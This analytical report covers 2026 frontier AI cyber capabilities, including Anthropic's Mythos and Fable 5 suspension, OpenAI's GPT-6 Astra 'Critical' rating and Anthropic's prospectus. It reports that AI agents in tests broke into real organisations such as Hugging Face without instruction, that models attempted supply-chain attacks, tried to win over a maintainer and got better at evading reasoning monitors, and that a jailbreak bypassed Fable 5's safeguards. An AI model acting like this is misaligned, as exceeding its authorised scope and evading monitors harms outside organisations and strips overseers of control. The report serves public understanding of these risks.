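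The simulated network also had no defenders, so a model could succeed by eventually finding a way through, however easy it would have been to detect. Real companies may have staff and software watching for intruders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm at step 8 may never reach step 9. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, the intruder would get through unnoticed only about 19% of the time, and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 12%. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how even weak defences can stop a long attack.

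But many organisations are poorly defended, and an attacker with an automated tool can try hundreds of them. Even a 12% success rate would be very useful to a criminal who does not care which company pays, though it would disappoint an attacker with one chosen target. AISI's test is therefore better evidence that attacks on weak networks will increase than that well-guarded networks will collapse.

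### What the sceptics argued

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that Mythos Preview was in line with the existing trend. Anthropic's figures partly support him on finding flaws, since Opus 4.6 was already good at it. The exploit results are harder to fit to a smooth trend, but a test can exaggerate a jump if a task has many steps and the model gets no credit until it can do all of them. Steady improvement at each step can then look like sudden success. A model that improves steadily can still become dangerous, so Marcus's argument counts more against Anthropic's use of the word "watershed" than against its decision to restrict access.

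Security experts objected that most of the evidence was missing, as they had after Anthropic's espionage report. The objection is weaker this time because Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, committed to a deadline, and published examples that maintainers had confirmed. But it was still asking readers to accept a claim about thousands of flaws based on a handful of examples.

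Other critics suspected that the model was not ready for sale. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, dismissed the campaign as fear-based marketing. Mythos Preview did work, since partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement and AISI tested it soon after, but it may have been too expensive to offer to everyone. When Fable 5, a model of the same class, returned to sale in July, Anthropic let most subscribers use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week charged for it separately. Cheng and colleagues called the model's skill at exploits "one of" their primary motivations, so there may also have been commercial ones. If commercial reasons alone would have delayed the release, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though its motives don't affect the validity of the patches or AISI's results.

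### Predictions, and how quickly others caught up

Anthropic's measurements cover flaws, exploits and costs, but its statements about consequences are forecasts. *Project Glasswing* warned that the fallout from the spread of these abilities "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Carlini and colleagues expected a tumultuous period in which attackers might have the advantage, after which defenders would gain more from AI than attackers. They compared this to fuzzing, in which software feeds a program millions of random inputs to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzing would help attackers, but it is now a standard tool for defenders.

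None of these forecasts includes a probability, and the ones about harm have no deadline. The comparison with fuzzing is reasonable, but it assumes that owners install patches. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn the public description of a patch into a working attack faster and more cheaply than a skilled person, who has usually needed days or weeks. Anyone slow to update would then be in more danger after a patch is released than before.

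Anthropic's one testable prediction was that comparable models would appear elsewhere within 6 to 12 months, between October 2026 and April 2027. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April score on AISI's network test in May, about one month later. By June, Anthropic was describing GPT-5.5 as publicly available. Later in the year, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating in its own framework.

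Whether the forecast was too slow depends on what "comparable" means. One score from ten attempts does not show that GPT-5.5 could match Mythos Preview's work on exploits, and Anthropic still claimed in June that its newer Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But other leading American companies were much closer behind than Anthropic had suggested. That supports its warning that the ability would spread, and weakens any impression that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous. It also left defenders little time, since a lead of a month or two is shorter than the 135 days Anthropic allowed for disclosing a single flaw.

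Spread to open-weight models is more serious, since anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. There is little evidence on these models. In June Anthropic found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce a simple exploit at the centre of the Fable 5 dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could too, so the result does not show that open-weight models had reached the level of Mythos Preview.

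### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

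Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies had contacted senior officials by the next morning.

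On Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. An official said the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company, while Anthropic's side described an ultimatum without warning or details. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived early that evening. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

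The formal ground in Lutnick's letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official gave a more immediate reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that officials wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its defences.

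Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic had also been in a separate dispute with the Pentagon for months over military uses of Claude. The jailbreak therefore seems to have triggered an order that part of the government already wanted.

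In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called, as S&P Global (2026) reported, and he acknowledged that the order had not gone through an interagency review. His account is compatible with the earlier ones if the call prompted officials to act on an assessment they already had. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had arranged to test Anthropic's models before release. But officials had only about a day between Jassy's call and the letter to evaluate the jailbreak itself.

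### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models the company tested could write the same demonstration code.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question any defender would ask. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the behaviour a normal feature of models that write secure code.

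David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, disagreed. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* quotes him as saying it was hard to see how a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" was not serious. He also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic and the security experts judged the jailbreak by its output, which was ordinary, while officials seem to have judged it by the abilities the safeguards were meant to block, and to have feared that one gap meant there were others. That fear had some basis, because Anthropic itself thought it was probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But nobody has published evidence that Amazon's method unlocked any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic says testers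 had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. A filter against one narrow technique would have done little to keep the model from foreign intelligence services, so the government probably also wanted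 Anthropic's cooperation.

### Whether the government acted on Anthropic's own warnings

Anthropic's warnings help explain why the government singled out Fable 5. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Officials left GPT-5.5 on sale, though Anthropic said it could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. They treated Fable 5 differently because of what they believed it could do with its safeguards off, which Anthropic had spent two months describing to the public. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the company invited government scrutiny by warning so loudly about Mythos's cyber abilities.

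The order was based on more than the warnings. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments, and the jailbreak, the dispute over the partner list and the quarrel with the Pentagon all contributed. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By the end of June, officials were therefore worried about powerful models in general, not only about the company that had warned most loudly.

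Anthropic warned in April that the unrestricted model was dangerous and said in June that the safeguarded one was not. These positions were consistent, but Anthropic had asked the public to trust its judgement on both, and the government accepted the warning more readily than the reassurance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) still supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was transparent and grounded in technical facts.

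The suspension lost Anthropic sales of its best model while it was preparing to offer shares to the public. That loss is only weak evidence that the company was sincere in April, because a loss is evidence of a speaker's beliefs only if the speaker expected it. Future warnings could be stronger evidence of sincerity, because any developer that calls its own model dangerous now knows that the government may take the description seriously enough to remove the model from sale.

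## GPT-6 Astra in 2026: a "Critical" cyber rating after real breaches

On September 1, 2026, two months after Claude Fable 5 returned to sale, OpenAI announced that it had given its new model, GPT-6 Astra, the highest cyber rating in its safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into a real company during a security test, although nobody had told them to. Readers of the warning therefore already had an example of what such models could do, though it involved no human attacker.

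### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI has two cyber levels. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a "High" model as one that can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

The "Critical" level requires much more independence than the lower one. A model is "Critical" if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems (those with strong added protections) and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

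On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of internal tests "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It published no scores, and two days later Ali (2026) complained about this in *OpenAI's Astra may be 'Critical.' The proof is still private*. On September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the "Critical" threshold.

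The precautionary classification had become a finding within 25 days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had done this with its biological precautions in 2025. The finding is easier to dispute than a "cannot rule out" statement because critics can compare the test results with the definition.

The definition still leaves room for judgement, since OpenAI doesn't specify how many counts as "many" or what counts as "hardened". OpenAI described the rating more loosely to the public, as an ability to attack well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That description would include a model that needs occasional human help, but the formal condition on zero-days allows no human intervention.

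### The evidence for the rating

Astra's most quoted result, a score of 100% on ExploitBench, is also its least reliable. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two zero-days in the process.

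OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, common tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints about where to look. Astra produced a browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The finished exploit let an attacker run commands on a computer whose browser opened a malicious file. On the operating system, Astra took 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

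OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers but withheld the product names, so outsiders cannot yet check these results. The operating-system result resembles what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview and Linux in April. Astra may therefore not have been the only model past the threshold OpenAI set for a "Critical" rating.

Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the tests, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm's FrontierCyber tasks use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

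| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 tasks | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Tasks labelled Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Tasks labelled Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Tasks labelled Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Tasks labelled Elite (seven) | 0 | 0 |
| Long attacks in several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The overall gain is large, but Astra barely improved at evasion, which an attacker would need in a network that people are monitoring. The difficulty labels are a poor guide because Irregular assigned them by prediction, and Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones.

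Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding, which OpenAI also printed in its system card, is awkward for the company because both conditions for a Critical rating refer to hardened systems. OpenAI may have got different results because it put in more effort. Its browser test took 41 hours in total and used many agents. If OpenAI has described its tests correctly, Astra can break some hardened targets but not reliably. However, two products are weak support for the word "many", and readers have only OpenAI's account of both.

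### What OpenAI restricted and what it sold

OpenAI sold Astra for general work but restricted most of its offensive cyber capabilities to vetted users. It announced at launch that it would offer the model first to a limited set of organisations, then within days to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, and other defenders were to get them later through Daybreak Blue, an access level for people and organisations whose identity OpenAI has checked.

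In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that required a demonstration exploit when it had ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On simulated attacks that the target's owner has authorised, it completed 7.4% and 76.9% respectively. Sol, the weaker model, had completed 5% and 8% of the two kinds of task with ordinary access, so the public got no more help with exploits from Astra than from Sol.

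A blogger wrote in *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) that the model had shipped "minus the part that had earned it the rating". That fairly describes what customers could buy, but the model still had the cyber ability, restricted by refusals and filters. The Fable 5 affair had shown how much could depend on a single jailbreak.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. It accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

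The restriction probably cost OpenAI less than Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview off general sale cost Anthropic, because most customers want a model for programming and office work. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

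### Breaches by the developers' own agents

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. The breach involved Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra.

Two outside groups examined the incident and published separate reports on the same day in August: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

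Other testers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then reported its own case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had given agents access to the open internet, with some safety filters off. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm. A private security tester also disclosed such actions, CyberScoop reported.

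These were failures of control, not misuse, because nobody had asked the agents to attack outside organisations.

The breaches do support one part of the cyber warnings. They show that the ability to break into networks exists outside simulations, because Hugging Face was a working company that had not agreed to take part in a test. Sceptics could reasonably doubt this while the only evidence came from test ranges and Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

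The breaches are much weaker evidence of how often criminals will use that ability. A criminal has to get access to a capable model, overcome its safeguards, avoid the police and profit from the attack. OpenAI's agents faced none of these obstacles. OpenAI believes, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If it is right, a customer could not simply have repeated it.

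It is also uncertain how far OpenAI has solved the problem of control. In a test modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. On September 28, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victims depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

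### What the company gave up

OpenAI gave up training time, computing power and one finished product between July and November 2026.

| What OpenAI did | For how long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Need for safer training environments and better evidence of the model's behaviour |
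| Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | From August 7, in stages | Possible Critical rating |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | Not good enough at staying within its authorised scope |
| Paused training of its most capable models again | From late September until shortly before the November release | Agents had reached outside systems |

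OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that the company's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It does not estimate what the delays cost, but a company racing its competitors would not stop training its best models without a serious reason.

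These are costly signals, but most of them are evidence that OpenAI took loss of control seriously, not that it believed its cyber rating. OpenAI stopped training and shelved GPT-6.1 because it feared what its models might do by themselves. Only the controls on Astra after August 7 and the limits on its sale follow from the cyber rating, and OpenAI justified even those partly by the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers and officials would also have expected any company to pause after a public breach, whether or not it was sincere.

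These costs must be weighed against the launch, which came two days after the rating. That gap is less damning than it looks. OpenAI had been strengthening Astra's safeguards since at least August 7 and seems to have announced the rating when the product was nearly ready, so the more relevant delay is 27 days. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

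OpenAI published its fullest evidence in the system card on launch day, so nobody without early access could examine the case for the rating or the safeguards before the model went on sale. OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days before it declared Astra Critical. The company slowed down for several weeks, but it did not treat its highest cyber rating as a reason to stop.

### How others read the rating

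Much of the press accepted the rating but disagreed about whether it was good or bad news. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*, reported that the model had crossed the threshold. The headline of Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* was reassuring, though the article listed the perfect ExploitBench score among its main points. Akshay E's *Too dangerous for public?* used the language of 2019 about a model that was going on sale.

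An Axios headline had simplified the August announcement in a similar way. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) put the delay in its headline, but its text kept the words "cannot rule out" and described a narrower pause, on internal work that did not meet the new security requirements.

In *Preparing for Impact* (2026), Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, passed on the rating as a reason to prepare and told organisations to expect changes in AI-driven attacks. Warnings are meant to be used this way, but ThaiCERT relayed OpenAI's assessment without making its own, so its notice adds no evidence that the rating is right.

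In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket, Gooding found unintentional comedy in how OpenAI's announcement compared a well-behaved Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The article reported Astra's zero-day discoveries as fact, but added that independent tests had revealed scope violations and gaps in monitoring. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, but it concerned the Hugging Face breach, not the rating.

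### October to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, so shelving GPT-6.1 had delayed the next Astra by about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

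OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates both new models Critical for cyber. OpenAI had treated GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model it released in September, as only High. Within eight weeks, the Critical rating applied not just to OpenAI's flagship but also to a model that *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers for "everyday work". That launch page puts office documents, computer use and programming ahead of cybersecurity, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider the Critical label its best advertisement.

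thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting bad news plainly. The company had found that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well and had tightened their refusals in response. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. thezvi argues that such monitoring has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. The safeguards were thus weakening in some respects while the rating called for stronger ones.

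Reports of control failures continued. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian article based on a Guardian report, lists Australia's health ministry and US government websites among the real systems that AI agents had attacked in recent months.

The strongest outside evidence for the rating came in December, three months after OpenAI declared it. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections than its earlier ranges and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With only 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be lower than 100%, but is unlikely to be below about 78%. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according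 to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. AISI sells no models and had no reason to play down their abilities, so its mistake suggests that well-informed outsiders can underestimate the danger too.

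The result still falls short of the formal definition of Critical. Because of a setup error, the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login credentials. The test therefore did not show that they could break in from outside, which an end-to-end attack requires. AISI also tested versions without the public safeguards, and the network had no cloud services, real users or security staff, as UNIAN notes. AISI plans a new version with separate starting points inside and outside the network.

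Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice without waiting for that version. It thought the simulated network was probably better protected than those of many real companies, and advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Peter Haigh, one of its senior technical officials, said the advice was not new but had become more urgent.

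## Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026: the same warnings under legal liability

Anthropic and OpenAI largely chose for themselves how to word their warnings about Mythos and Astra. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic repeated many of its warnings in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, part of a filing called Form S-1. The law regulates a prospectus much more closely than the earlier warnings, and buyers of the shares can sue if it misleads them, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to be accurate than it has in a system card. But the law mainly punishes companies for hiding dangers and does much less to stop them from exaggerating those dangers.

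### What Anthropic told investors

According to an Associated Press report in Mint, risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. The quantum-computing company Quantinuum came second with 50,400, so a long list of risks does not by itself mean a dangerous product. The content of Anthropic's warnings is more unusual than their length. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern times to warn investors about threats to humanity's existence.

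ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the prospectus's main sentence on catastrophic risk. Anthropic writes there that people "within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic thinks the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

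Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI to find flaws, write malware and avoid detection. Anthropic added that misuse in biology could do even more harm, and that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

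Anthropic describes these dangers mostly as threats to its business. It wrote that even an accident with a competitor's model could cause a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt Anthropic. Before the filing, the website The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Anthropic mostly did, though it kept the blunt reference to existential risk.

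### The wording compared with the system cards

The prospectus is firmer than Anthropic's 2025 documents and vaguer than its 2026 ones. In 2025, Anthropic said it took precautions for Claude Opus 4 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic scientific training. The prospectus's phrase "have demonstrated" is much stronger and sounds as if a precaution has become a finding, as happened with OpenAI's cyber rating for Astra.

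But Anthropic still uses "could" in the sentence and does not specify whether the malicious actors are undergraduates or experienced virologists. The system cards separate these groups, and Anthropic warned about both in the June 2026 card for Mythos 5. The prospectus sentence is compatible with either warning, so it is not evidence that Anthropic has learned anything new about what novices can do.

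Anthropic also changed its emphasis on safeguards with the audience. When it defended Fable 5 in the summer, customers and officials needed reassurance, and it stressed how well the model's safeguards had held up in testing. In the prospectus, where investors needed a warning, it said that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have already got around them. Both accounts can be true.

A prospectus also leaves out the reasoning that makes a system card useful. Anthropic's risk reports give an "overall assessment of risk" for each type of threat. A risk factor in a prospectus does not have to include test results, a probability or a judgment of whether the danger is high or low.

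### What the law requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, requires companies to describe the material factors that make their shares a risky investment. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC discourages generic warnings. Since 2020, it has required any company whose risk section exceeds 15 pages to include a short summary of the risks.

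The threat of lawsuits has the opposite effect. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing contained a false statement of material fact, or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

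Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious danger, and its shares fell from the offering price of $83 to $50 when the danger became known. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion if all 980 million shares in the offering qualified. Anthropic could reduce the damages only by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

Detailed warnings can also help protect a company from lawsuits over its optimistic forecasts. Congress created a safe harbour for companies' forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. For those offerings, courts apply an older doctrine, under which specific warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast misled investors. Anthropic told investors that AI could greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach, so its lawyers had good reason to describe in detail what might go wrong.

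### Dangers that had already happened

A company can mislead by warning that something "may" happen when it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew that a researcher had passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed investors to sue Facebook over similar statements. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without a ruling.

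Anthropic seems to have written its risk factors with such cases in mind. It states that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber tests, and that one of them got administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. According to Mills, Anthropic wrote that AI models, including its own, "have exhibited" behaviour resembling blackmail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports only that models could do this, so its readers would not learn that models already had.

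These admissions are more informative than the general warnings because they concern events that outsiders can investigate. But Anthropic had already disclosed the break-ins, so repeating them revealed little new information.

Anthropic's warning that its safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" is harder to defend, because one of its own risk reports describes a long failure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, nearly the whole first year of the ASL-3 protections, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges with its models. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many had no screening that could have stopped even a CB-1 attacker. Whether "may" misled investors would depend on what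 else the filing told them and what they already knew.

### Why exaggeration costs so little

Someone who buys shares despite an exaggerated warning has lost nothing if no catastrophe follows, while someone scared away by the warning may have missed a profit but generally cannot sue. The Supreme Court considered almost exactly this situation in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). Blue Chip had to offer shares cheaply to retailers under an antitrust settlement. One retailer claimed that the company had deliberately made its prospectus gloomy so that retailers would decline and it could sell the shares to the public for more. The Court held that only people who had bought or sold shares could sue under the main anti-fraud rule.

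Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the warning in the prospectus whether or not its managers believed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the managers believe the warning. If there is a 99% chance that the warning would appear if they believe it and a 90% chance if they don't, reading it raises the observer's estimate to only about 52%.

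The second figure is high partly because of what Anthropic had said before. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had left out the subject, investors could later have asked why it omitted a risk he had discussed publicly.

Warnings do carry one legal risk. Anthropic cautions investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). A coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A written warning can help to prove that a company knew. But years of system cards and essays already show what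 Anthropic knew, so repeating the warnings in the prospectus added little to this risk, and the original warnings are better evidence of sincerity.

Liability adds more credibility to a company's reassurances than to its warnings. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Shareholders could sue if it did have such evidence. But the statement covers only what Anthropic found, and the company has revised a similar one. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the company wrote to Congress blaming such incidents on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, then backed away from the letter.

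### Candid, routine or too mild

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the University of Pennsylvania, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk", because Anthropic wants money to build more autonomous AI and concedes that its safety work may fall behind. Anthropic did write in the filing that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

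Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Michael Hiltzik, in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), thought the filing went further than most but was still "a fair example of the genre". Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) argues that the warning is there because securities law requires it. Custom and law explain why Anthropic wrote a long list of risks, but not why the list includes an admission, absent from ordinary boilerplate, that its product has shown abilities useful for making biological weapons.

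Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("Concerns have been raised"), and treats controlling AI as an ordinary engineering problem. Amodei's public statements support him, because they are much stronger than that wording. Besides his estimate of 10% to 25%, Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet.

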